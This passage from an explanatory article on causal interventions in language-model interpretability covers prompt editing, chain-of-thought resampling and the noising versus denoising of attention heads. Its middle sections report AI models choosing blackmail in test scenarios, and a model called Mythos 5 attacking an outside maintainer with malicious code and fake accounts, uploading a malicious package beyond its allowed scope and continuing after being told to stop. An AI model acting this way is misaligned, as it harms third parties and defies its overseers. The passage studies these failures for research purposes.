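Researchers can also express the same change in several ways and check whether the result holds. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates something close to this with a system called CHIVE. CHIVE first runs a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. A second model reads the replies and picks out unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each time editing the prompt, sampling new replies and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate model judges how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

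One of the prompts asked Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, rounds down and adds the second argument, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 replies, Gemma gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b without changing the arithmetic, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 replies.

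This edit was also a compound treatment, because it both removed the suggestion of a range and shortened the names. But when the agent tried other names, "upper" and "lower" triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Length doesn't easily explain this pattern, so the most likely explanation is that names suggesting a range misled the model. This is a good explanation of what the edits did, but it doesn't show how Gemma computes the range internally or why training left it prone to this mistake. Karvonen and colleagues exclude both from what they mean by an explanation.

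These experiments also tested three tools for interpreting activations: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations), and natural-language autoencoders (which describe an activation in prose). An AI agent read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions. This held for two target models and for agents built on models from three companies.

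The tools' output usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but not a causal link between them. Among claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included an explicit statement that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. The agent had to guess causes from concepts that appeared near each other, so it was using evidence of association, the first of Pearl's levels, to answer a question about intervention, the second.

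The result does not apply to activation patching. Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations, because an agent that could change the prompt or the activations might have been able to run something close to the experiment it was supposed to predict. The test also measured only how well the agent predicted the effects of edited prompts. Similar tools had helped in earlier tests where researchers deliberately trained a model to have a hidden behaviour.

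### Editing a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token becomes input for the tokens after it, so the reasoning is both an effect of the prompt and a possible cause of the answer. A researcher can stop the model partway through, replace a sentence and let it continue. This edit is as exact as an edit to the prompt, because later tokens depend on earlier ones only through the text and the activations computed from it.

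In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into the reasoning of four models in two fictional scenarios. In one, the model may blackmail an employee by threatening to expose his affair. The other is similar but involves whistleblowing. The inserted sentences were ones that might discourage such behaviour, for example by expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns. Some were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model's reasoning in other runs. All three kinds had effects near zero on how often the models resorted to blackmail or whistleblowing.

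Macar and colleagues then had each model write the inserted sentence. At a chosen point, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model, kept those closest in meaning to a target such as doubt, and let the model continue from there. These sentences had much larger effects than the foreign ones, in some cases eliminating the blackmail entirely. Macar and colleagues call them on-policy, because the model could plausibly have written them at that point, and call the foreign sentences off-policy.

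They give two reasons for the difference. First, inserting a sentence the model didn't generate creates text unlike anything it would write, so what follows may be a poor guide to its normal reasoning. Overwriting activations with values the model never reaches raises a similar concern. Second, reasoning models correct errors, so a model that reads a sentence at odds with the rest of its plan can ignore it or argue against it and carry on.

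The paper's figures suggest that much of this correction happens later in the reasoning. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the plan in the text right around the insertion 64.7% of the time, almost as often as resampled ones (67.4%). The two kinds of sentence differed far more in their effect on the final decision, so many models probably changed course after a handwritten sentence and later returned to blackmail.

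In other experiments, reported in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disrupted correct reasoning from nine open-weight models by, for example, inserting random characters, Wikipedia passages, false facts and wrong steps. The models still usually reached the right answer. Recovery often began with an expression of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check", and it could more than triple the length of the reasoning. A near-zero effect on the final answer may therefore mean that the edited step was unimportant, or that the model reasoned at much greater length to recover from the edit.

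Paraphrasing the reasoning made the models less accurate, even though its content was supposed to stay the same. The paraphrases contained fewer expressions of doubt, so they may have removed something the models use to catch mistakes. Paraphrased reasoning should therefore not be assumed to be a neutral baseline. However, von Recum and colleagues paraphrased all the reasoning up to the chosen point, while their other disruptions changed only the latest step. As with prompts, the amount of edited text could account for some of the difference in accuracy between paraphrasing and the other disruptions.

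Inserting a handwritten sentence shows what happens when someone else puts a thought into the model's reasoning, which is useful to anyone hoping to steer a model this way. Resampling a sentence shows what would have happened if the model's own reasoning had gone differently, which is usually more relevant to how the model normally works. But a resampled sentence changes more than one thing at once. For example, a model expressing doubt in its own words may also mention a particular alternative that a handwritten sentence leaves out, and that alternative, rather than the doubt, may change the decision.

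### Removing an idea that keeps coming back

A model may repeat the content of a deleted sentence a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the content stopped reappearing, and counted the attempts. Statements about self-preservation, such as that the model's survival should come first, disappeared after about one to four attempts. Removing them had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail, while removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the talk of survival was mostly a rationalisation.

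This method measures a sentence's effect only in runs where the deleted idea never returned, and those runs may differ in other ways. A run that never mentions the affair again may have abandoned blackmail for an unrelated reason, which would make the deleted sentence look more important than it was. Such selection is less likely to explain the near-zero effect of self-preservation statements. But that result covers only what the model wrote, and a model could still compute something related to its survival without writing it down.

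Macar and colleagues also used written reasoning to construct a version of the nested counterfactual Y(a, M(a')). They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as that a professor favoured answer B. For each of 40 questions where the hint worked, they picked a piece of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied its first few sentences into a prompt with no hint, let the model finish, and repeated this with longer and longer portions. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual. So the text could carry the hint's influence without mentioning it. The size of that influence is less certain, because they had chosen reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, and any reasoning that leads towards an answer tends to make that answer more likely.

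### Replaying a security incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models could break into computer systems. The task was to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network, but the models also had access to the real internet. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project run by someone unconnected with the test, and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. No harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs.

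In its reasoning, the model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. This suggested an innocent explanation, that it attacked them because it lacked evidence that they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident with more evidence. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its full history with a written summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, corrected the misleading word "personas", and added up to 16 clarifications. The model then continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, with another AI system inventing the responses to its commands so that nothing reached the internet.

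Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. The innocent explanation therefore fails, at least in the replay. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section stating that the accounts belonged to real people outside the exercise and telling the model not to attack them. The model still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

The replay did not isolate the effect of any single fact. Some clarifications indicated that the accounts were real, one put them outside the authorised targets, and another indicated that the attack would not reach the hidden data anyway. Runs with fewer than 16 clarifications used a random selection of them. Not separating the facts matters little for the main result, because if the clarifications have no effect together, they have none individually, unless some cancel out. It matters more for the final section, which combined a statement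 of fact with a direct order and an instruction to undo earlier actions. Any of these three could have stopped the model in the other 22 runs.

The replay also started after the model had posted a disguised attack on the project's page, and its summary already contained a ranked list of next steps. The experiment is therefore evidence about whether more information would have made the model stop, not whether it would have prevented the model from starting.

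Replays of a separate incident come closer to testing the effect of a single fact. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, during an exercise that was supposed to have no internet access. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on replays that changed what the model saw just before it committed to the upload. Adding signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model took actions outside the test environment about 45% of the time with or without those signs. But a single line stating that the server was live on the public internet, and not a replica, stopped it from uploading the package by its original route in every run. In 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

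The position of a message also mattered. Anthropic inserted a reminder that the model should interact only with systems named in its task. The model stopped immediately 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the text, but 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Treatment variation irrelevance fails here too, because the same words had a different effect in a different place. Position may also help explain why 16 clarifications within a long summary had so little effect in AISI's replay, although that experiment did not test it.

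### What the model said when asked

Järviniemi and colleagues also stopped the model and asked it about the attack. Once the summary contained about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when they let it continue without the question, it attacked. Several other models, including some from OpenAI, showed the same gap between their answers and their actions.

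The results suggest that Mythos 5 could draw the right inference from its summary when asked, and that this ability did not prevent the attack. They don't establish that the model knew it was harming someone and carried on. The question is itself an edit to the prompt, and the answers and attacks came from different runs, so asking about harm may have led the model to consider something that played no part in its reasoning when nobody asked. The question's wording also affected the results. When the question was whether the software's maintainer was real, rather than whether the attack would harm a real person, the gap remained for Mythos 5 and two other Claude models but nearly vanished for the OpenAI models.

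### When a model suspects a test

A replay can change what a model reads about its situation, but it cannot safely make the situation real. In AISI's replay, another AI system invented every response, so a model that said the maintainer was simulated was correct. Because the researchers could only imitate a real environment, the replay does not show whether Mythos 5 would attack a real person under the same instructions.

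Suspicion that a scenario is simulated can bias the results in either direction. A model may attack more readily if it thinks its targets are fake, or behave better than usual if it suspects that researchers are testing its conduct. In only 9% of its replayed runs, Mythos 5 considered whether the responses to its commands were simulated, so Järviniemi and colleagues think their main findings about it stand. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replay because it was too suspicious. In 89% of its runs on a larger set of 100 invented scenarios, it stated that the responses were fabricated.

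The larger set also shows how suspicion of being tested can affect comparisons between models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5 and none for the newer Opus 5.5. But the newer Claude models also raised the possibility of a conduct test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have better judgement or may just be better at recognising tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much each contributed to the lower rates. Counting only the runs where a model mentions no suspicion would not solve this, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and the remaining runs may differ in other ways.

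More realistic prompts might reduce suspicion, but they can also increase it. In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took the many real websites it found as a sign of "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". Someone with the model's weights could try to remove the suspicion directly from its activations and see whether its behaviour changed. They would need to know which components or directions carry the suspicion and what to replace their values with.

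## Why removing and restoring a component give different answers

Suppose a researcher thinks that one attention head carries a particular piece of information, such as the name that completes a sentence or an indication that the model is being tested. The researcher could remove the head's contribution from a run that shows the behaviour and see whether the behaviour stops, or insert it into a run that lacks the behaviour and see whether it starts. These two tests can give different results. In GPT-2 small, the head that helps most when researchers insert its contribution ranks only twelfth by the damage from removing it. Neither measurement is mistaken, and full access lets researchers work out exactly where the difference comes from.

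### Four runs of one model

Let a be the clean prompt and a' the corrupted prompt. In the indirect object task, a might be the sentence about John and Mary at the store, and a' the same sentence with three unrelated names. Y is the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and M is the activation of the head under study. Each prompt can be run with the value of M from a or from a', which gives four combinations.

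| Run | Prompt | Value of M comes from | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | a | a | Y(a) |
| Corrupted | a' | a' | Y(a') |
| Noised | a | a' | Y(a, M(a')) |
| Denoised | a' | a | Y(a', M(a)) |

Noising puts the corrupted activation into the clean run, and denoising puts the clean activation into the corrupted run. In both mixed runs, everything that doesn't depend on M keeps the value that the prompt gives it, and everything downstream of M is computed afresh from the mixture. Vaidvanathan and colleagues define three quantities from these runs:

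- pure indirect effect: PIE = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')
- natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))
- interaction: INT = NIE − PIE

PIE is what the corrupted run gains when the researcher restores M, and NIE is what the clean run loses when the researcher corrupts M. Both are called "indirect" because they measure the part of the prompt's influence that passes through M. INT measures how much more M matters when the rest of the model processes the clean prompt than when it processes the corrupted one. If INT is zero, noising and denoising give the same answer.

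The total difference between the clean and corrupted outputs also includes what changes when everything except M switches to the clean prompt. This is the pure direct effect, PDE = Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a'). Adding the terms gives

Y(a) − Y(a') = PIE + PDE + INT.

So the separate contributions of M and the rest of the model don't generally add up to the whole. The remainder is their interaction, which belongs to both. Noising counts all of the interaction as part of M's effect, and denoising counts none of it.

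### The same names for different quantities

Researchers use the names of these effects inconsistently, so it helps to check the formulas when comparing papers. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) defines the natural indirect effect with the input held at its baseline. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call that quantity PIE and use Pearl's name for the other indirect effect. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland had already distinguished "pure" from "total" effects in 1992, and *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) notes that Pearl kept their definition of the pure direct effect but renamed it "natural". *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* combines both sets of terms into "pure natural" and "total natural" indirect effects. An "NIE" reported in a paper may therefore be the effect of either noising or denoising.

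Which prompt is called "clean" and which "corrupted" can also be a matter of choice. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought this kind of analysis to language models with prompts such as "The nurse said that". In one example, GPT-2 gave "he" about 0.14 times the probability of "she". Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to about 13. To measure a component's indirect effect, they kept the nurse prompt and gave the component its value from the man prompt. This is denoising if the man prompt is called clean, and noising if the nurse prompt is. The experiment gives no reason to prefer either labelling, because neither prompt is a damaged version of the other.

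### When a component needs help, and when it has a substitute

Two toy cases show how much the measures can differ. Let B, the bypass, stand for everything that carries information to the output without going through M. M and B both equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. The noised run therefore has M = 0 and B = 1, while the denoised run has M = 1 and B = 0.

| Rule for the output | Clean | Noised | Denoised | Corrupted | NIE | PIE | INT |
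|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only if both are 1 (AND) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 if either is 1 (OR) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| M + B (sum) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the AND rule, corrupting M destroys the output, but restoring M doesn't bring it back because B is still missing. A researcher who only used denoising would conclude that M is irrelevant. A researcher who only used noising would make the same mistake under the OR rule, where restoring M brings the output back but corrupting it has no effect because B can produce the output alone. The two methods agree when the output is a simple sum.

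Pearl describes a medical version of the AND case. A patient takes aspirin if and only if they receive a treatment, and the treatment works only with aspirin. Neither would help without the other, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, although the treatment cures the patient.

Heimersheim and Nanda say that denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other. Their example also shows how easy it is to read too much into "sufficient". An imaginary model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that responds to the combination raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. Denoising the head alone does nothing, since the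 word "Peace" is still missing, but denoising the neuron restores the answer completely. The neuron's clean value already contains the result of the head's work and everything else that led up to it, so restoring the answer this way doesn't show that the neuron can do the task by itself.

Similar cases turn up in trained models. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) examines a transformer that has to follow rules given in its prompt. The paper reports that, for one subtask, restoring two of the inputs to the second layer's attention brings accuracy back to the clean level. Yet the model does not need that attention, because the first layer has already written the answer into the residual stream. This is close to the OR rule, with the first layer's output as the bypass. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables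 of data, and finds a case where removing a head does the most damage in one layer but restoring a head helps most in another.

### Why every component has a bypass

B was a design choice in the toy cases, but a transformer's residual stream always provides one. Later layers receive r + h, where h is the output of an attention head and r is everything else in the stream at that point, including the outputs of the other heads in the same layer. If h is instead the output of an MLP, r is the stream that the MLP reads from.

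Write r' and h' for the corrupted values. In the four runs, the later layers then receive:

- clean: r + h
- corrupted: r' + h'
- noised: r + h'
- denoised: r' + h

Noising and denoising make exactly the same swap between h and h'. The only difference is whether r or r' accompanies it.

A bypass can make the measures disagree because later layers do more than add up weighted inputs. If they only added, h would contribute the same amount whatever accompanied it. A later attention head, for instance, computes where to attend by multiplying a vector from the current position by vectors from earlier ones. If M supplies one of the factors and the bypass supplies the other, the size of M's effect depends on the bypass. Neurons also respond nonlinearly to their inputs, and layer normalisation rescales the whole stream, so a change of a given size can have less effect when the rest of the stream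 is large.

### Distance and curvature

Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive an exact expression for the interaction. Let δ_M = h − h' be the change in M's output between the two prompts, and δ_B = r − r' the change in the bypass. Let Ψ be the function that the later layers compute, taking the residual stream to the output score. Then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B.

H̄ is an average of Hessians. A Hessian is a table of second derivatives, which records how the slope of a function in one direction changes as its input moves in another. If z' is the residual stream in the corrupted run, the average is

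H̄ = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∇²Ψ(z' + s δ_M + t δ_B) ds dt.

As s and t vary from 0 to 1, the point in brackets covers a parallelogram whose four corners are the streams in the four runs. The formula measures how much moving in the direction M moved changes the slope in the direction the bypass moved, averaged over this parallelogram. It applies to standard transformers because their usual operations are smooth enough to have these derivatives.

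It also implies that the interaction is at most the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature anywhere in the parallelogram. The interaction is therefore small if changing the prompt barely changes M, if it barely changes the bypass, or if the later layers are nearly linear over that region.

A one-number example shows why distance matters so much. Suppose the residual stream is a single number that equals 1 in the corrupted run, and the output is its square. On the clean prompt, M and the bypass each add 1. The corrupted output is then 1, both mixed outputs are 4, and the clean output is 9, so PIE is 3, NIE is 5, and INT is 2, or 40% of NIE. If M and the bypass each add only 0.1, PIE is 0.21, NIE is 0.23, and INT is 0.02, or about 9% of NIE. Moving M and the bypass a tenth as far makes the interaction a hundred times smaller but shrinks PIE and NIE much less.

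The distances in the formula are between activations, and they may be large even when the prompts are worded similarly. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested six heads from the indirect object circuit by gradually moving the patched activation from its clean value to its corrupted one. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as expected when M changes and the bypass doesn't.

The dependence on curvature affects what benchmarks can test. Some benchmarks use transformers compiled from short programs, so the correct circuit is known in advance. These models store each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and most effects add. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component on any pair of inputs. A method could therefore do very well on these benchmarks without being tested on the interactions that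 make noising and denoising give different results in an ordinary language model.

Curvature also causes errors in attribution patching, which researchers often use because patching every component separately takes many runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the output at a single run, using the clean run for noising and the corrupted run for denoising. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) finds that the errors come mostly from how the later network responds to the patch, and adds a second-derivative term to correct them. This term corrects for curvature along M's own path, but INT depends on curvature between M and the bypass, so noising and denoising would still give different answers even if the correction were perfect.

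### How much the rankings disagree

In practice, researchers often use patching scores to rank components and study the ones at the top. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models by average NIE and again by average PIE, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, and a value near 0 means that one ranking says almost nothing about the other. They ran every patch exactly, without the gradient shortcut. For GPT-2 small, the results were:

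| Task | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | The names trade places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A gendered word replaces a profession | 0.603 |
| Completing a range of years | The starting year changes to one ending in 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | Unrelated names replace all the names | 0.509 |

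The disagreement could be much greater in larger models. The correlation for indirect objects with unrelated names fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, and the correlation for ranges of years fell to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

The two indirect object rows concern the same model and task, so the disagreement can't be a property of the circuit alone. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the distance between prompts, since those in the top two rows are very similar. This also helps explain why Vig and colleagues found, to their surprise, that direct and indirect effects in GPT-2 added up to roughly the total effect, even though the model is nonlinear. The prompts in one of their datasets differed only in a pronoun.

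But similarity may not be the whole explanation. The prompts about years differ only in two digits, yet their correlation is among the lowest. In the top two rows, either prompt in a pair can serve as the clean one. Suppose a dataset uses each pair equally often in both orders, always scoring the clean prompt's answer against the other prompt's answer. Reversing a pair turns noising into denoising, so NIE and PIE swap values and INT changes sign. The average interaction over the two orders is then exactly zero, however large it is for each prompt. A dataset close to this balance will show high agreement for a reason unrelated to curvature. This cancellation can't occur in the bottom two rows, because a prompt with three different names has no indirect object to identify and a year ending in 01 rules out almost no answers. Averaging the absolute value of INT would show how much of the agreement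 comes from cancellation.

The low correlations should also be interpreted with caution. A rank correlation gives every head equal weight, and many heads do almost nothing on a given task. Small differences can reorder these heads, which lowers the correlation even if the measures agree about the important heads. This probably matters more in larger models, which have more heads. But the reordering doesn't account for the result in GPT-2 small, where the measures disagree about some of the most thoroughly studied heads in the field.

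### The most helpful head that is easy to remove

Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small (L9H9) is one of the three name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured its effect on 1,000 pairs of prompts with unrelated names. Restoring it in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest gain from any of the model's 144 heads. Corrupting it in the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. The interaction was −2.281, nearly as large as the pure effect and opposite in sign.

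| Head | Class | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
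| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

L9H9 behaves much like M under the OR rule. Its clean output carries the name "Mary", so inserting it into a run that has no information about Mary makes a big difference. In the clean run, the rest of the model also has that information, so removing the head has little effect. Restoring L9H6 in the corrupted run helps the model choose "Mary", but so does corrupting it in the clean run. Whether L9H6 appears to help or hurt the task therefore depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

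L5H5 and L3H0 are closer to the AND rule. They help signal that a name has occurred twice, and later heads use this signal to avoid copying "John". In the corrupted run, neither "John" nor "Mary" appears in the prompt, so restoring the signal can't make the name movers copy "Mary". In the clean run, "Mary" is in the prompt and the signal is useful, so corrupting L5H5 lowers the score by 1.082.

Each measure therefore misses a different part of the circuit. Four of the backup name movers, which closely resemble the name movers, rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE. A researcher who used noising to pick the top 26 heads, the size of the published circuit, would also miss L9H6. Using denoising instead would miss most of the early steps. All nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads are in the top 26 by NIE, but only L5H5 is by PIE. The S-inhibition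 head L8H6 ranks first by NIE and 133rd by PIE.

All these scores are averages, and results vary widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of PIE across prompt pairs is larger than the average. The averages are still precise because they cover 1,000 pairs, but they can be a poor guide to a head's effect on any particular pair.

### Is the interaction an error?

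One could treat the interaction as contamination. A researcher studying a component wants to describe that component alone, but the result of noising also depends on the state of everything around it. On this view, PIE is the better measure because it keeps the bypass from changing, and a good experiment keeps INT as small as possible.

The results for GPT-2 small count against this view. Ranking heads by PIE removes the interaction, but it also removes nearly all the heads that detect the repeated name, because their contribution is almost entirely interaction. Choosing more similar prompts doesn't solve the problem either. When the names only swap places, NIE and PIE nearly agree, but both miss the induction heads. Ranking by NIE leaves all four of them, including L5H5, out of the top 26.

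In a similar debate among medical statisticians, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that this quantity, which researchers often regard as a nuisance, can describe something real about a disease. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it leads to cancer only while the reflux is present, which makes this a case of pure interaction. High doses of radiation can permanently damage the reproductive organs, and this causes infertility even after the exposure ends, which is a pure indirect effect. Doctors can use this distinction to tell whether removing the original cause is still worthwhile.

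*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreements between noising and denoising to classify the connections in a circuit. It labels a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and a sum if both do. In the paper's experiments, OR connections typically joined alternative routes for the same function, and AND connections often joined routes for different functions that the model needed together. The method depends on comparable thresholds for the two tests, because if the noising test is more sensitive, some sums will look like ANDs.

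The sign of INT also follows the known roles of heads in GPT-2 small fairly well. It is negative for the name movers and most of the backups that resemble them, and positive for the heads that detect repetition. But the sign alone doesn't identify a head's role, since it is positive both for L10H7, which pushes the output towards the wrong name, and for L5H5, which is helpful. A negative interaction also doesn't show which other component overlaps with M, because B lumps together everything outside M. A researcher has to patch several components at once to find out. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that single-component scores from the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

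Researchers also already knew the heads' roles in GPT-2 small, because Wang and colleagues had removed heads in groups. In an unfamiliar model, a researcher would see a positive or negative interaction without knowing the roles behind it. The interaction is better treated as information than as error, but it mostly helps the researcher decide where to look next.

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. The two components that contributed most directly to the correct letter's logit had much smaller effects when the researchers patched them and let the later layers respond. The researchers had no satisfying explanation, but suggested that later layers might weaken logits that were too strong, or that mixing activations from two prompts might have unintended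 effects. Measuring the effects of both removing and restoring these components would show whether those effects depend on the state of the rest of the model, but not which explanation is right.

Measuring the interaction takes much less compute than searching through groups of components. Noising each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small takes 146 runs per pair of prompts, including the corrupted run that supplies the replacement values. Denoising every head as well adds 144 more.

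### Why neither number is the component's true effect

Both 2.575 and 0.294 are exact effects of interventions on L9H9, and a better experiment would not reveal one of them to be the real effect. The first is the effect of changing the head's output while the rest of the model processes three unrelated names, and the second is the effect of changing it while the rest processes the clean prompt. A different corrupted prompt would change both the background and the inserted values, and could give different numbers again. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* notes that in mediation generally, direct and indirect effects "are not uniquely defined" when the treatment and the mediator interact.

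Averaging the two numbers would produce a single score but hide the most useful part of the result. In the toy cases, the average of NIE and PIE is 0.5 both under the AND rule, where M is useless on its own, and under the OR rule, where the bypass is a perfect substitute for M. The average also divides the interaction equally between M and the bypass, although nothing in the network requires an equal split.

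Noising has an advantage for studying how the model normally works, because it leaves the rest of the model in the state that the clean prompt produces, at least until the patch takes effect. But L9H9's low NIE does not show that the head is idle when nobody intervenes, because it could be doing most of the copying in a model that performs well without it. Denoising shows that the head's output can carry the answer, but in a run where the heads that normally guide it have nothing to detect.

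Which number to use depends on the researcher's goal. Corrupting L9H9 alone would do little to stop GPT-2 small from naming Mary, and L8H6 or L5H5 would be a better place to start. L9H9 is the right starting point for someone who wants the model to name Mary in a sentence about other people.

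## How the replacement value and the choice of prompts change the result

Removing a head's contribution means putting something else in its place, because later layers still need an input. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues corrupted L9H9, they took the replacement from a prompt with three unrelated names. They could also have used zeros, an average over many prompts or random noise. Each replacement deletes different information, so the choice can change the result for the same head.

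### What each replacement removes

Let h(x) be a head's output on prompt x. We can write h(x) = c + v(x), where c is the head's average output over a chosen set of prompts and v(x) is the difference between h(x) and that average.

| Replacement | Change to the head's output | Information removed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −c − v(x) | Everything, including what is the same on every prompt |
| Mean over the chosen prompts | −v(x) | Whatever varies across those prompts |
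| Value from another prompt, x' | v(x') − v(x) | Whatever differs between x and x', with the information from x' put in its place |

If every prompt in the set is an English sentence that stops just before a name, the constant part c can encode that the text is English and that a name comes next. Zero ablation deletes this information along with the identity of the name, and the model may fail because it lost either one. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that circuits needed more components to keep performing well under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

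The choice of prompts determines which features of the input vary and which stay constant. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which components process the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" shows which ones process the language and may not affect the components that retrieve the city.

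Researchers can easily hold something constant by accident when they choose prompts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a programming task in which the two prompts in each pair used the same variable name, but different pairs used different names. Patching within pairs never changed the name, so it missed the part of the circuit that copies the name to the output. Mean ablation used an average over all the prompts, which removed the name, so it found that part.

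Values from another prompt also add information, which may be wrong. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested a model that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced the activations throughout the model with averages, it was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about a player of a different sport, it was never right, because the replacements supplied the wrong sport. If the original and replacement values are drawn independently from the same set, the squared size of the change is also twice as large on average as under mean ablation.

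Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the harm from misleading replacements "spoofing" and distinguish it from the harm of losing information. To reduce spoofing, they search for the single constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions across the task. For a typical component in the indirect object task, this constant did 33% as much damage as the mean, 18% as much as a value from a random prompt and 11% as much as zero. None of the four replacements carries any information about the current prompt, so Li and Janson attribute the extra damage entirely to spoofing. If they are right, most of the damage researchers measure when they ablate a component comes from the replacement. But using their constant only shows how well the model could have done without the component. To find out what happens when the component receives "Alice" instead of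 "Mary", researchers still need a value from a prompt about Alice.

Researchers usually add Gaussian noise to the vectors that represent the input words, which damages the prompt as a whole instead of changing a chosen fact. They then use denoising to see which activations bring the answer back. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the result is very sensitive to the amount of noise, since the model can still find the right answer with slightly less noise than the original study used. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) varied the noise level in GPT-2 small from 0.01 to 5 and found that the circuit changed with it.

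### Nodes, edges and paths

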